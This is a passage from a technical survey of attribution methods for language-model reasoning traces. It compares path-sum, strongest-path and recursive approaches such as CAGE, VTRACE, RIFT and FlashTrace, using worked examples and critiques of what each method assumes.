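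$$a^{x_\tau} = A_{\tau,:} + \sum_{i=\tau-1}^{1} A_{\tau,i}\,A_{i,:},$$

where $A_{i,:}$ means the whole of row $i$. Read literally, this is one row of $A + A^2$, so it stops after two edges. In the example it gives $a$ a score of 0.502 and $b$ a score of 0.410, for a total of 0.912. The missing 0.088 belongs to the paths that pass through both $g_1$ and $g_3$. The loss can be much worse in a longer trace. If the prompt feeds only $g_1$, and each later token draws only on the one before it, Equation 3 gives the prompt no credit at all for $g_3$.

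Equation 4 gives the full sum. Equation 3 would agree with it if the finished row $Y_{i,:}$ replaced $A_{i,:}$, because the earlier token's row would then already include its own indirect influence. Walker and Ewetz state that the prompt scores from Equation 3 sum to 1, which is true only with this correction. Their ablation study, which compares versions of CAGE with different rules for the weights, refers to propagation by Equation 4. The experiments therefore probably used the full sum, and anyone reimplementing CAGE should use it too.

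### Katz's status index and the choice of γ

The formula comes from the study of social groups. *A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis* (Katz, 1953) used it to measure a person's status by who chose them as well as by how many people did. In the paper's invented example, six people name the members of their group who know what is going on. F gets four votes, D three and A only two, but A's votes come from F and D.

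Katz added indirect choices to the direct ones, with less weight for longer chains. If $C$ is a table with a 1 wherever one person chooses another, and $\gamma$ stands for Katz's constant, his table of total influence is

$$\gamma C + \gamma^2C^2 + \gamma^3C^3 + \cdots = (I-\gamma C)^{-1} - I.$$

With the constant set to one half, A comes first with 0.47, followed by F with 0.45 and D with 0.41. VTRACE uses the same formula with the table of edge weights in place of the table of choices.

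Katz interpreted the constant $\gamma$ as the probability that a single link is effective, where 0 means no influence gets through and 1 means none is lost. He treated the links as independent and equally effective, so a chain of $k$ links is effective with probability $\gamma^k$. He presented this as a reasonable first approximation.

People can choose each other in circles, so Katz's series has no last term. Its sum is finite only if $1/\gamma$ is greater than the largest eigenvalue of $C$, which describes how fast the powers of $C$ grow. In a token graph every eigenvalue is zero, so the series ends and its sum is finite for any $\gamma$, but the convergence condition then gives no basis for choosing $\gamma$.

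The choice can change the ranking. Applied to the example's table as it stands, $\gamma = 0.5$ gives

$$a: \quad 0.5(0.04) + 0.25(0.462) + 0.125(0.0704) = 0.144,$$

$$b: \quad 0.5(0.30) + 0.25(0.110) + 0.125(0.0176) = 0.180.$$

Now $b$ ranks first, as it does whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.67. When $\gamma$ is very small, nearly all the credit comes from direct edges, so the ranking approaches that of direct-only attribution.

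VTRACE first divides the table by its largest entry, here 0.8, which moves the point where the ranking changes to about 0.54. The result depends only on the ratio of $\gamma$ to the largest entry, so the same $\gamma$ can have different effects on different tables. Yuan and colleagues' scores worked best with $\gamma = 1$, which they made the default. But when they applied the same path sum to edge weights from IFR, an earlier method that traces information through a network's components, values around 0.5 worked best. This difference may reflect the scales of the two tables rather than how far influence travels.

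In a long trace, $\gamma$ can have a very large effect. Suppose that every token has an edge of weight $w$ to every later token, and that $m$ tokens lie between the source and the target. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ paths through exactly $k$ of those tokens, so the path sum is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{m}{k}(\gamma w)^{k+1} = \gamma w(1+\gamma w)^m.$$

With $w = 0.01$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the sum is about 210 when $\gamma = 1$ and about 0.73 when $\gamma = 0.5$. CAGE cannot produce such large totals, because each receiver's weights sum to 1. VTRACE doesn't have that limit, and the same growth can favour tokens early in the sequence.

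Real traces have uneven weights, but long paths do contribute to VTRACE's scores. Yuan and colleagues measured how much of the answer's credit went to the image as they included longer paths:

| Paths included | Image's share of the credit |
|---|---|
| direct edges only | 0.7% |
| up to two edges | 1.6% |
| up to eight edges | 6.2% |
| all paths | 8.5% |

More than a quarter of the image's final share appears only when the sum includes paths longer than eight edges, so stopping early would change the scores considerably. However, a larger share for the image isn't necessarily more accurate.

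### A random walk back to the prompt

When each generated token's incoming weights sum to 1, a prompt token's path sum is the probability that a random walk backward from the answer ends at that token. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current token's sources, chosen with probability equal to its edge weight. The walk stops when it reaches a prompt token.

In the example, the walk goes straight from $y$ to $a$ with probability 0.04, straight to $b$ with probability 0.30, and to each of the three reasoning tokens with probability 0.22. From $g_1$ or $g_2$ it goes to $a$ with probability 0.80. From $g_3$ it goes to $a$ with probability 0.50, or to $g_1$ with probability 0.40, from which it may continue to $a$. The walk ends at $a$ with probability 0.5724, which is the path sum.

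The scores of reasoning tokens have a different meaning, because the walk passes through these tokens and doesn't stop there. The path sum from $g_1$ to $y$ is

$$0.22 + 0.40 \times 0.22 = 0.308,$$

which is the probability that the walk visits $g_1$ at some point. A walk that visits $g_1$ still ends at $a$ or $b$, so its probability counts towards a prompt token's score as well. It would therefore be wrong to treat 0.308 as a share of credit that $g_1$ takes away from the prompt.

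These visiting probabilities also show how the path sum uses the table. CAGE takes the direct prompt scores of every generated token and weights them by the chance that the walk visits that token:

$$\text{score of } a = 1(0.04) + 0.308(0.80) + 0.22(0.80) + 0.22(0.50) = 0.5724.$$

The first term is the answer's own direct score, the only term that direct-only attribution includes. The other terms come from the reasoning tokens.

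Since each step goes backwards and the walk can stop only at a prompt token, the prompt scores for a single target must sum to 1. CAGE therefore gives the prompt all the credit, even when the model relied on knowledge from its training. Suppose a prompt contains an article about a Canadian bank and then asks for the capital of Canada, which the article doesn't mention. The model answers "Ottawa" from what it learned in training. The question deserves some credit, because without it the model would not have named a city. But CAGE distributes a full unit of credit among the sentences of the prompt, as it would if the article had stated the answer, so the total doesn't measure how much the answer depended on the prompt.

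One solution would be to add a source for the model's stored knowledge, where the walk could also stop. If $g_2$ took half its influence from that source and split the other half among its existing sources in the same proportions as before, $a$ would score 0.484, $b$ would score 0.406 and stored knowledge would score 0.110. CAGE has no such source, and adding one would require a way to measure how much each generated token depends on stored knowledge.

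Setting $\gamma$ below 1 ends the walk with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, so some credit never reaches the prompt. This doesn't solve the problem, because the amount lost depends only on the number of steps, not on whether the model used stored knowledge. A long calculation based entirely on figures in the prompt would lose more credit than a one-step answer from memory.

VTRACE's totals can be larger or smaller than 1, but they don't measure dependence on the prompt either, because they vary with the table's largest entry.

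### VTRACE's score for each token

The entry $R_{ij}$ in VTRACE covers every path from one source to one receiver. Yuan and colleagues then combine these entries into a single score for each token $r$. They add up all the influence that reaches the token from earlier tokens and all the influence that leaves it for the target:

$$\text{In}(r) = \sum_{i<r}R_{ir}, \qquad \text{Out}(r) = \sum_{j \in \text{target}}R_{rj}.$$

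The score is

$$u_r = \bigl(1 + \text{In}(r)\bigr)\,\text{Out}(r).$$

The 1 accounts for paths that start at the token, and the incoming term for paths that start earlier and pass through it. Multiplying the paths into a token by the paths out of it gives every combination of the two, so the score is the total weight of all paths to the target that start at the token or go through it.

In the example, neither prompt token has any incoming influence, so their scores remain 0.5724 and 0.4276. This would change if $b$ drew on $a$, which VTRACE allows because its edges can connect prompt tokens. Suppose there is an edge of weight 0.5 from $a$ to $b$, with $\gamma = 1$ and no rescaling. Then

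$$u_a = 0.5724 + 0.5(0.4276) = 0.786,$$

$$u_b = (1 + 0.5)(0.4276) = 0.641.$$

Both scores include the paths from $a$ through $b$ to the answer, which have a total weight of 0.214, so VTRACE's scores don't divide the credit into separate shares. Each score is closer to an estimate of what would be lost if that token were removed, since removing $b$ would break the paths that pass through it as well as those that start there.

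This makes sense for a test that removes tokens, but it can mislead someone looking for the original evidence. A question word such as "cap" may score highly because it passes on information from the image, even if it contributes little of its own. Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE with and without path summing but didn't report a separate test of the incoming term, so it is unclear how much that term helps.

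VTRACE then masks the image, the text, or both, and rescales all the image scores by one common factor to balance images against text. The rescaling changes how image patches rank against words, but not how patches rank against one another.

### Calculating scores for one answer

Both published formulas use a matrix inverse, which contains the path sum for every pair of tokens. Someone who wants to explain only one answer doesn't need most of those numbers. A single backward sweep is enough. Let $h_i$ be the path sum from token $i$ to the target, and set $h_y = 1$. Then work backwards through the sequence with

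$$h_i = \sum_{k>i}w_{ik}h_k,$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the edge from $i$ to $k$. By the time the calculation reaches a token, it has already found the values for all the later ones. In the example:

- $h_{g_3} = 0.22$
- $h_{g_2} = 0.22$
- $h_{g_1} = 0.22 + 0.40(0.22) = 0.308$
- $h_b = 0.30 + 0.20(0.308) + 0.20(0.22) + 0.10(0.22) = 0.4276$
- $h_a = 0.04 + 0.80(0.308) + 0.80(0.22) + 0.50(0.22) = 0.5724$

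This procedure is called a triangular solve. It uses each edge once, and $T$ tokens have at most $T(T-1)/2$ edges, so the work grows with the square of the sequence length. For 3,000 tokens, it takes about 4.5 million multiplications. A target with several tokens needs only one sweep, because the calculation can add a starting value of 1 at each target token as it goes.

Computing the full inverse with a general-purpose routine takes about $T^3$ multiplications, or 27 billion for 3,000 tokens. A routine that uses the triangular shape takes about a sixth as many, which is still 1,000 times as many as one sweep. Katz had already recommended solving a set of linear equations without computing any powers of the table.

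VTRACE's incoming scores require a second sweep, which runs forwards and adds up the influence that reaches each token from all earlier ones. The published pseudocode computes the full inverse instead, but two sweeps would give the same scores for a chosen target.

At 3,000 tokens, the saving may hardly be noticeable on a modern graphics processor, which can do trillions of multiplications per second. It matters more for longer sequences: at 30,000 tokens, a general inverse takes 27 trillion multiplications, while one sweep takes about 450 million. The full inverse is still convenient for someone who wants to click on any token in a trace and see its sources immediately. For CAGE, the computation needed to build the table will usually matter more than either calculation.

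Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, use the backward sweep in FlowTracer, a method that identifies important reasoning tokens so that training can emphasise them. Their edge weights are averages of attention weights. After finding $h_i$ for every token, they replace each weight with

$$w'_{ik} = \frac{w_{ik}h_k}{h_i}.$$

The new weights leaving each token sum to 1, provided some path connects the token to the answer. So if a token sends most of its influence to a line of reasoning that the model later abandons, FlowTracer redirects all of that influence to the paths that reach the answer.

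Dong and colleagues then give every question token the same amount of flow and follow it forwards. In the example, $a$ and $b$ would both start with 0.5, although their path sums are 0.5724 and 0.4276. Equal starting flow is reasonable for finding which reasoning tokens carry the most flow, but it discards the difference between $a$ and $b$ that prompt attribution is meant to measure. For prompt attribution, the values of $h$ from the first sweep are more useful than the final flow.

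### What the path sum assumes

The formula adds up the paths in a table exactly, but the total may not describe the model accurately. The formula treats influence as linear, so contributions from different paths can be added, and a change in one contribution causes a proportional change in the total. Language models often don't work this way. In the café problem, the answer depends on multiplying the number of crates by the number of bottles in each, so the effect of changing one number depends on the other.

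Linearity also fails when the model repeats itself. Suppose $g_2$ restates $g_1$, and the model would have given the same answer without $g_2$. The path sum still adds 0.176 to the score of $a$ for the path through $g_2$. Without the paths through $g_2$, $a$ would score 0.396 and $b$ would score 0.384, and the lead of $a$ would fall from 0.145 to 0.013.

Jin and colleagues argue that the path sum would be correct if attention stayed fixed, because influence would then be linear and could be computed by multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products. But changing a prompt can change which tokens the model attends to. Even with attention fixed, the feed-forward parts of a real network are not linear, so the sum is still an approximation.

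Multiplying the weights along a path assumes that each token passes on its sources in fixed proportions. This may be the most serious problem for CAGE's sentence-level graph. If $g_1$ is a sentence containing one fact from $a$ and another from $b$, and the answer uses only the fact from $b$, the direct path through $g_1$ still gives 80% of its credit to $a$. Moving that credit, 0.176, to $b$ would reverse the ranking, with scores of 0.396 for $a$ and 0.604 for $b$. Smaller nodes make such mixtures less likely, but the internal state at a single token can also combine information from several sources.

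An example from Walker and Ewetz shows how hard this is to judge in practice. They gave a model five facts and told it to list three, and it listed the second, third and fifth. They then used CAGE to attribute the last two sentences of the list. CAGE attributed those sentences to the third and fifth facts, but also to the second, which the model had already listed. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of its earlier choices to avoid repeating them. That is plausible, but CAGE would produce the same pattern if the model had used the first listed sentence only as a guide to formatting, because the path through that sentence would still lead back to the second fact.

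The path sum also omits inhibition, since both methods set negative edge weights to zero. A source gets no credit for helping indirectly by weakening an intermediate step that would have counted against the answer, because both edges on that path are negative.

Walker and Ewetz intend CAGE as a simplification. They point out that many established methods also use linear approximations, including integrated gradients and attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices from successive layers. They argue that such approximations can reveal the main factors behind a model's output. To justify removing negative weights, they cite earlier methods that suppress negative signals in the intermediate stages of an explanation.

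These precedents show that the assumptions are common, but not that they are accurate for long reasoning. Integrated gradients uses many small linear steps to explain one prediction. CAGE multiplies together the results for many separate predictions, so an error in one edge affects every path that uses it. Evidence that the resulting scores predict the effects of changing the prompt would be a stronger defence.

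Walker and Ewetz suggest that future versions could use signed weights or more complex rules for combining influence. Signed weights could represent inhibition again if a suitable scaling kept them stable. They would not help when the model uses only one of two facts in a sentence, because the sentence has a single weight that doesn't distinguish between the facts.

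## Following one strongest path or a limited number of steps

The path sum counts every path, however weak. RIFT scores each token by its strongest path, while other methods keep several branches of the graph or stop after a few steps. What each method discards depends partly on how it measures path strength.

### Three rules for the strongest path

A path can have several edges, so a method needs a rule for combining their weights into one strength. The largest-product rule multiplies the weights, as the path sum does, and keeps the path with the highest result. The widest-path rule scores each path by its weakest edge and keeps the path with the highest score. The least-resistance rule assigns each edge of weight $w$ a resistance of $1/w$, adds the resistances along each path as for wires in series, and keeps the path with the smallest total.

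On the café problem, all three rules choose the path from "12" through "84" and the "75" in the subtraction. They don't always agree. Here are three invented paths from one source to one answer:

| Edge weights | Product | Weakest edge | Series resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.20 | **0.190** | 0.20 | 6.05 |
| 0.40, 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.40 | **5.00** |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.125 | **0.50** | 6.00 |

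Each rule selects a different path. The product rule selects a path with a weak edge of 0.20 because the path's other edge is nearly perfect. The widest-path rule ignores the number of edges, so the extra step in the third path does not lower that path's score.

Resistance punishes a weak edge more than a product does. The path with the largest product is also the path with the smallest total of $-\log w$, so both rules add up a cost for each edge:

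| Edge weight | Cost under the product rule | Cost under the resistance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 |

Under the product rule, one edge of 0.01 weakens a path about as much as seven edges of 0.5. Under the resistance rule, it weakens the path as much as fifty. Strong edges can also make up for weak ones in a product, since doubling one weight cancels the halving of another. They mostly can't with resistance, because even an edge of weight 1 has a resistance of 1. Improving the strong edges therefore lowers the total only a little, and the weakest edge largely determines it.

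Jin and colleagues found that, in most of their datasets, resistance predicted the effect of replacing a token better than the product did. They hypothesize that content travels through a few strong routes. If so, a route with one very weak link probably carries little content, even if its other links are strong.

The rules also respond differently to scaling. Halving every weight in the table doubles all resistances and halves every path's weakest edge, so neither the resistance ranking nor the widest-path ranking changes. But products shrink more on longer paths, so the product rule can switch to a shorter one. The widest-path and resistance rules therefore avoid the problem of choosing $\gamma$, VTRACE's constant for weighting longer paths. CAGE instead divides each receiver's weights by their own total, which can change the result under any of the rules.

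### Finding the best path without listing paths

Starting at the answer and repeatedly following the strongest incoming edge can miss the path with the largest product of edge weights. Suppose the answer has incoming edges with weights of 0.6 from one reasoning token and 0.4 from another. The first reasoning token has an edge of 0.2 from each of five prompt tokens, while the second has an edge of 0.9 from a single prompt token. Following the strongest edge gives a path with a product of 0.12, but the path through the second reasoning token has a product of 0.36. This method also gives a score to only one prompt token.

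Dynamic programming avoids both problems by solving small parts of the problem and reusing the answers. The best path from a token must start with an edge to some later token and continue along the best path from there. So if the best scores of all later tokens are already known, it is enough to compare one option for each outgoing edge. The calculation is the backward sweep used for the path sum, with the sum replaced by a maximum or minimum:

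| Rule | Starting value at the target | Best score $h_i$ of an earlier token |
|---|---|---|
| Largest product | 1 | $\max_k \, w_{ik}h_k$ |
| Widest path | $\infty$ | $\max_k \, \min(w_{ik}, h_k)$ |
| Least series resistance | 0 | $\min_k \, (1/w_{ik} + h_k)$ |

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the edge from token $i$ to a later token $k$. In the café example, the product rule gives:

- the "75" in the subtraction: $0.90$
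- "84": $\max(0.05,\; 0.50 \times 0.90) = 0.45$
- "12": $\max(0.02,\; 0.45 \times 0.45) = 0.2025$

If the calculation also records which option was strongest at each token, it can reconstruct the strongest path from any source. The sweep for the strongest path takes as much computation as the sweep for the path sum.

### RIFT's path through the layers

RIFT applies the resistance rule to a larger graph, which has a separate node for every token after every layer. Node $(\ell, i)$ is token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and layer 0 holds the input embeddings. Each edge crosses exactly one layer, either staying at the same token or moving to a later one. Its weight, which Jin and colleagues call a conductance, is

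$$c_\ell(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar A^\ell_{ij} + \delta_{ij}\right),$$

where $\bar A^\ell_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ in layer $\ell$, averaged over the heads. The term $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. It represents the residual connection, which carries a token's state forward to be added to the layer's update.

For a network with $L$ layers and an answer position $t$, let $B_\ell(j)$ be the smallest resistance from node $(\ell, j)$ to the answer. RIFT starts at the top layer with $B_L(t) = 0$ and sets every other $B_L(i)$ to infinity. It then works down one layer at a time:

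$$B_{\ell-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j}\left[\frac{1}{c_\ell(i,j)} + B_\ell(i)\right].$$

The score of source $s$ is $1/B_0(s)$, so a lower resistance gives a higher score.

In a made-up two-layer network, the answer position gives the source 0.04 of its attention in the first layer and 0.20 in the second, and both tokens give themselves 0.50 in each layer. One route moves from the source to the answer position in the first layer, a step of length $2/0.04 = 50$, and stays there through the second, a step of length $2/1.5 = 1.33$, for a total of 51.33. The other route stays at the source in the first layer, a step of length 1.33, and moves in the second, a step of length $2/0.20 = 10$, for a total of 11.33. RIFT uses the shorter route and gives the source a score of 0.088.

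In a deeper network, staying at the same token adds between 1 and 2 to a path's total distance per layer, while moving between tokens adds 2 divided by the attention weight. Over 28 layers, a path that moves once therefore accumulates between 27 and 54 from staying put. The move adds 20 if the attention weight is 0.1 and 200 if it is 0.01. A path through one intermediate token has to move twice. If the two moves are equally strong, each needs nearly twice the attention weight of the direct move for the indirect path to have the smaller total distance.

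Each layer compares up to $T$ destinations for each of $T$ tokens, so RIFT takes $O(LT^2)$ operations. For 28 layers and 260 tokens, that is slightly under a million edges. For prompts of at most 307 tokens, Jin and colleagues report 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on one processor thread, not counting the forward pass that produced the answer. If the time grew with the square of the length, a 3,000-token trace would take up to about a third of a second. Its head-averaged attention weights would occupy about 1 GB. RIFT also needs an attention implementation that returns those weights, which fast ones usually don't.

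Methods that combine all paths can also be fast. Attention rollout, which adds up every path in the same graph, took 0.1 milliseconds. Two other all-path measures, attention flow and effective resistance, took 73 and 56 seconds per prompt because Jin and colleagues solved them separately for each source.

Every RIFT path moves upward through the layers, a limitation that matters more for reasoning traces. When a model writes "84", it chooses that token at the top of the network and feeds it back in at the bottom as the next input. RIFT's graph has no edge for this step, so it covers the state route but not the text route. Running RIFT over a finished trace would show how the answer draws on the states at the prompt and reasoning tokens, but not how the prompt led the model to write the reasoning tokens. Someone could add the missing edges, or run RIFT once for each generated token and join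 the results, but Jin and colleagues tested only single-token answers read from the last prompt position.

### Methods that keep several routes

Ferrando and Voita introduced information flow routes in a 2024 paper of that name. Their graph also describes the inside of the network, with token states and model components as nodes. As Jin and colleagues describe it, the method extracts a subgraph of the most important edges for each prediction. A path remains only if all its edges are in the subgraph, but a source can still reach the prediction through several paths.

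Removing weak edges can discard a large total influence. Suppose an answer receives 0.01 from each of 100 reasoning tokens, and each of those receives 0.5 from the same prompt word. The 100 paths add up to 0.5. A cutoff of 0.05 for each edge would remove all of these paths but keep a competing direct edge of 0.10. So a pruned graph, like a single path, can miss influence that is spread thinly, even if the graph has many branches.

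Information flow routes also stay within one prediction. They don't trace a generated token back to the earlier prediction that produced it, so Yuan and colleagues treat the method as a measure of direct influence when they compare it with VTRACE.

FlowTracer, Dong and colleagues' method, keeps much more. It takes attention weights from a chosen range of layers and rescales each edge to $w_{ik}h_k/h_i$, where $h$ is again a token's path sum to the answer. This rescaling conserves flow, so everything that enters a reasoning token also leaves it.

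Multiplying the new weights along a path shows what FlowTracer preserves. For a path from $i$ through $k$ to the answer $y$, with $h_y = 1$,

$$\frac{w_{ik}h_k}{h_i} \times \frac{w_{ky}h_y}{h_k} = \frac{w_{ik}w_{ky}}{h_i}.$$

The middle token's $h_k$ cancels, as do the corresponding terms for intermediate tokens on longer paths. Each path therefore carries its original product divided by the total for all paths from the same source. In the café example, FlowTracer would send 83% of the flow from "12" along the strongest path, 9% through "84" alone and 8% straight to the answer. It drops only paths that don't reach the answer, so its results describe how influence divides among all the paths that do.

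Dong and colleagues present attention as a mixture of useful structure and noise that FlowTracer filters, and they don't claim that attention fully explains reasoning. They warn that the graphs may get noisier in very long contexts. FlowTracer also needs a clearly marked answer region, which an essay or a series of tool calls may not have.

### FlashTrace's weighted steps

FlashTrace limits the number of steps instead of the number of branches. Pan and colleagues first attribute the final answer to everything before it. Some credit reaches the prompt, and the rest falls on reasoning tokens. Those reasoning tokens become the target of the next pass, each weighted by the credit it has just received:

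$$Y^{(1)} = \sum_{j \in \text{reasoning}} a_j^{(0)}\,y_j.$$

Here $a_j^{(0)}$ is the score of reasoning token $j$ in the first pass and $y_j$ is its internal state. The formula has no cutoff for "important" tokens, so a token with a low score is still part of the target but has little effect on it.

The second pass gives new scores to the prompt and reasoning tokens, and the process can repeat. If $\rho_k$ is the share of credit that falls on the reasoning in pass $k$, the final score of a prompt token $p$ is

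$$a_p = a_p^{(0)} + \rho_0 a_p^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1 a_p^{(2)} + \cdots$$

Suppose the first pass in the café problem gives 0.02 of the credit to "12", 0.03 to the rest of the prompt and 0.95 to the reasoning. The second gives 0.10 to "12", 0.20 to the rest of the prompt and 0.70 to the reasoning. After one recursive step, "12" has a score of $0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.115$. Reasoning tokens still hold $0.95 \times 0.70 = 0.665$ of the credit, and stopping here discards it. If a third pass gave 0.15 to "12", its total score would rise to about 0.215.

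Pan and colleagues use one recursive step in their main experiments. In the token graph, this setting covers direct edges and two-edge paths, the same paths that Walker and Ewetz's formula, read literally, covers for a single target. It combines all of these paths rather than selecting the strongest. The result isn't an exact path sum, though, because FlashTrace adds the target tokens' states before scoring their sources, and contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel in that addition. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen but didn't see it harm their results.

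They tested different numbers of steps on MorehopQA. Besides deletion RISE, they report MAS, which adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the sizes of the changes in probability. Lower values are better for both metrics.

| Recursive steps | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

These numbers don't support Pan and colleagues' claim that the first step "significantly improves faithfulness". RISE gets slightly worse with every step, and MAS improves by only 0.004 before returning to its starting value. Information flow routes scored 0.146 on RISE and 0.228 on MAS in the same experiments, so FlashTrace already had most of its advantage before any recursion. That advantage probably comes from scoring the answer as one span.

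The recursion may help more on other tasks. In variable tracking, a model has to follow a chain of assignments, where one variable is copied from another, through a text full of distractions. FlashTrace placed between 51% and 76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of its ranking, compared with 14% to 25% for information flow routes. Recursion should matter for such chains, but Pan and colleagues don't report these results without it, so they can't separate its effect from that of scoring the answer as a span. The two methods' RISE scores were close, at 0.110 to 0.143 for FlashTrace and 0.102 to 0.161 for information flow routes. RISE could therefore also have missed an improvement on MorehopQA, where the results were flat.

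*Tokengeist* provides clearer evidence for tracing step by step, though its units are whole conversation turns. On TauBench, a set of conversations between users and tool-using agents, the share of true source turns it found rose from 18% to 87% on average when it traced each intermediate turn back through that turn's own context. This recursion also raised the share from 39.8% to 76.5% for a scorer that used only similarity of meaning and none of the model's internal values, so the gain didn't depend on one particular attribution measure. Recursion helps on this task because the original source can be several turns before the target, and direct scoring tends to pick out a turn in between.

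Pan and colleagues also compared FlashTrace with a slower version that traced every reasoning token separately. The slower version had a better RISE score (0.116 against FlashTrace's 0.128) but took 11.2 seconds against 0.72. They describe the two versions' performance as matching, but the gap of 0.012 is twice the whole range in the table above, which suggests that merging tokens into spans reduces accuracy on this dataset more than stopping early does.

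The FlashTrace paper reports a related weakness. When many tokens each contribute a little, FlashTrace spreads its scores thinly and can leave key evidence out of the top ranks. Formatting and connecting words can also receive more credit than their meaning justifies. For such cases, the paper recommends treating the scores as a rough guide to where the evidence is, or using the slower version.

### How much credit travels along longer paths

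Yuan and colleagues measured how far back the credit for a generated token goes. With VTRACE's direct edges, 22% falls on the token immediately before it and 58% on the 20 tokens before it. Information flow routes give similar figures of 17% and 53%. When VTRACE sums all paths, only 5% falls on the token immediately before, and 75% on tokens more than 20 positions back.

This explains why a short limit on path length can leave so little credit for an image at the start of a long sequence. Counting only paths of up to two edges, the limit in FlashTrace's usual setting, gave the image 1.6% of the answer's credit, compared with 8.5% when all paths were counted. FlashTrace uses different weights, so it may lose more or less of the image's credit.

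Yuan and colleagues also checked whether longer paths improved the rankings. They ranked image patches and question words separately, then tested each ranking by removing the top tokens and by restoring them. Longer paths helped in all four tests, and the full sum did best. FlashTrace's results were flat by contrast, even though both experiments measured the probability of a fixed response. The difference could come from the images, the edge weights or how FlashTrace merges tokens, but neither experiment isolates these causes.

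The constant $\gamma$ limits length more gradually by reducing the weight of longer paths. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a direct edge keeps half its weight and an eight-edge path keeps 1/256. The best value was 1 for VTRACE's weights but about 0.5 for those of information flow routes, so a limit chosen for one measure may be wrong for another. This is probably also true of a fixed number of steps.

### What one path offers a reader

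From a total of 0.245 for "12", a reader can tell that the number mattered but not how. The strongest path runs from "12" to "84", then to the "75" in the subtraction, then to the answer. A reader can compare each step with the calculation and see where a mistake entered. They can also test the path by changing "84" to "70", letting the model continue and checking whether the answer becomes 61. Tracing the path is particularly useful when two sources have similar totals but one influenced the answer through a sound calculation and the other through a misreading.

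RIFT's path also includes the layer at which information moved between tokens. In at least 94% of prompts, the best path from the token that held the answer was a single move to the answer position. The layer of that move may be where the model reads the answer, but Jin and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and haven't tested it by intervening on that layer. A single-move path is also less informative about the model's reasoning, because it contains no intermediate tokens.

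The main risk is that a reader mistakes the strongest path for the whole explanation. The strongest path carries 83% of the total from "12" in the café example, but only 31% of the total from $a$ in the example with five paths. A tool that displays a path could show this percentage next to it. The path's value and the total both come from backward sweeps over the same table, so the extra computation is small.

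The percentage also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. If it splits "84" into "8" and "4", and each carries half of the original token's influence on the next step, the strongest path from "12" falls from 0.2025 to about 0.101. The sum stays the same because there are now two such paths. A low score for the strongest path can therefore mean that the influence was weak, that it followed several lines of reasoning, or that one number took up two tokens. Grouping the digits into one node before searching for the path would rule out the last explanation, but someone would have to decide which tokens belong together.

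## When adding up paths favours early tokens

The path sum can give a token a high score because it has many weak paths to the answer. This makes sense if the number of paths reflects how the model used the token, but the number also depends on the token's position. Information in a language model moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token near the start of a text can reach the answer through all the tokens that follow it, while the token just before the answer has no tokens in between. Jin and colleagues argue that scores which combine all paths therefore mostly measure how early a token is.

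### How quickly paths multiply

In RIFT's layered graph, each step goes up one layer and either stays at the same token or moves to a later one. With two layers, a path has only one free choice, which is its position after the first layer. A source $d$ positions before the answer has $d+1$ options: its own position, the answer's, and the $d-1$ in between. With $L$ layers, the number of paths is

$$N(d) = \binom{d+L-1}{L-1}.$$

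A 28-layer model has 28 paths to the answer from the token just before it and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back.

A token graph has no layers, but its paths can multiply even faster. If every token has an edge to every later one, there are $2^{d-1}$ paths between two tokens $d$ positions apart. That gives one path from the previous token and about $6 \times 10^{29}$ from a token 100 positions back.

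### What happens when every edge is equally strong

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced two ways to combine the paths in a layered graph. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products, as the path sum does. Attention flow treats each weight as a pipe's capacity and finds the most that could flow from the source to the answer. Paths that share a pipe also share its capacity, so attention flow doesn't give full credit to every overlapping path.

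Jin and colleagues also use effective resistance, which treats the edges as wires and lets current spread over all of them. Adding wires in parallel lowers the resistance, so the score is its inverse.

The table gives each score for a graph in which every edge has the same weight $c$, which isolates the effect of position. The last column compares a token 100 positions back with the token just before the answer, in a 28-layer model.

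| Score | Value at distance $d$ | Advantage of the earlier token |
|---|---|---|
| RIFT's single path | $c/L$ | none |
| Attention flow | $c(d+1)$ | about 50 times |
| Inverse effective resistance | between $c(d+1)/L$ and $c(d+1)$ | never lower |
| Attention rollout | $c^L N(d)$ | about $10^{26}$ times |

RIFT gives every token the same score because every path has $L$ edges of equal resistance. Rollout gives every path the same product, $c^L$, so a token's total depends only on its number of paths. Flow grows more slowly than rollout because only $d+1$ useful edges leave the source. Each edge can carry its full capacity because its flow can go to a different position in the first layer, stay there, and move to the answer in the last layer.

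The result for effective resistance confirms a conjecture that Jin and colleagues credit to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025). That paper argues that early tokens have more chances to mix with others and refine their representations, while tokens near the end have very few.

Rollout still favours early tokens with real attention weights, which are not all equal and sum to 1 over each token's sources. Because they sum to 1, rollout describes a random walk down through the layers that can stay at a token or move to an earlier one, but never to a later one. If the answer is at position 200 and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, at least 93% of the credit falls on the first token after 28 layers, including the residual connections.

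Real models also don't spread attention evenly. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that preventing tokens from attending to later ones biases deep networks towards the start of the text, but that position encodings favouring nearby tokens partly offset this bias.

Abnar and Zuidema's own tests avoided this problem because the six-layer model they trained let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which gave every token the same number of paths to the output. The model had to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. Across 2,000 examples, rollout and flow had correlations of 0.71 and 0.70 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for the final layer's raw attention. They warned that both methods would favour initial tokens in models whose tokens can't attend to later ones, which include most current language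 models.

### An experiment with replaced tokens

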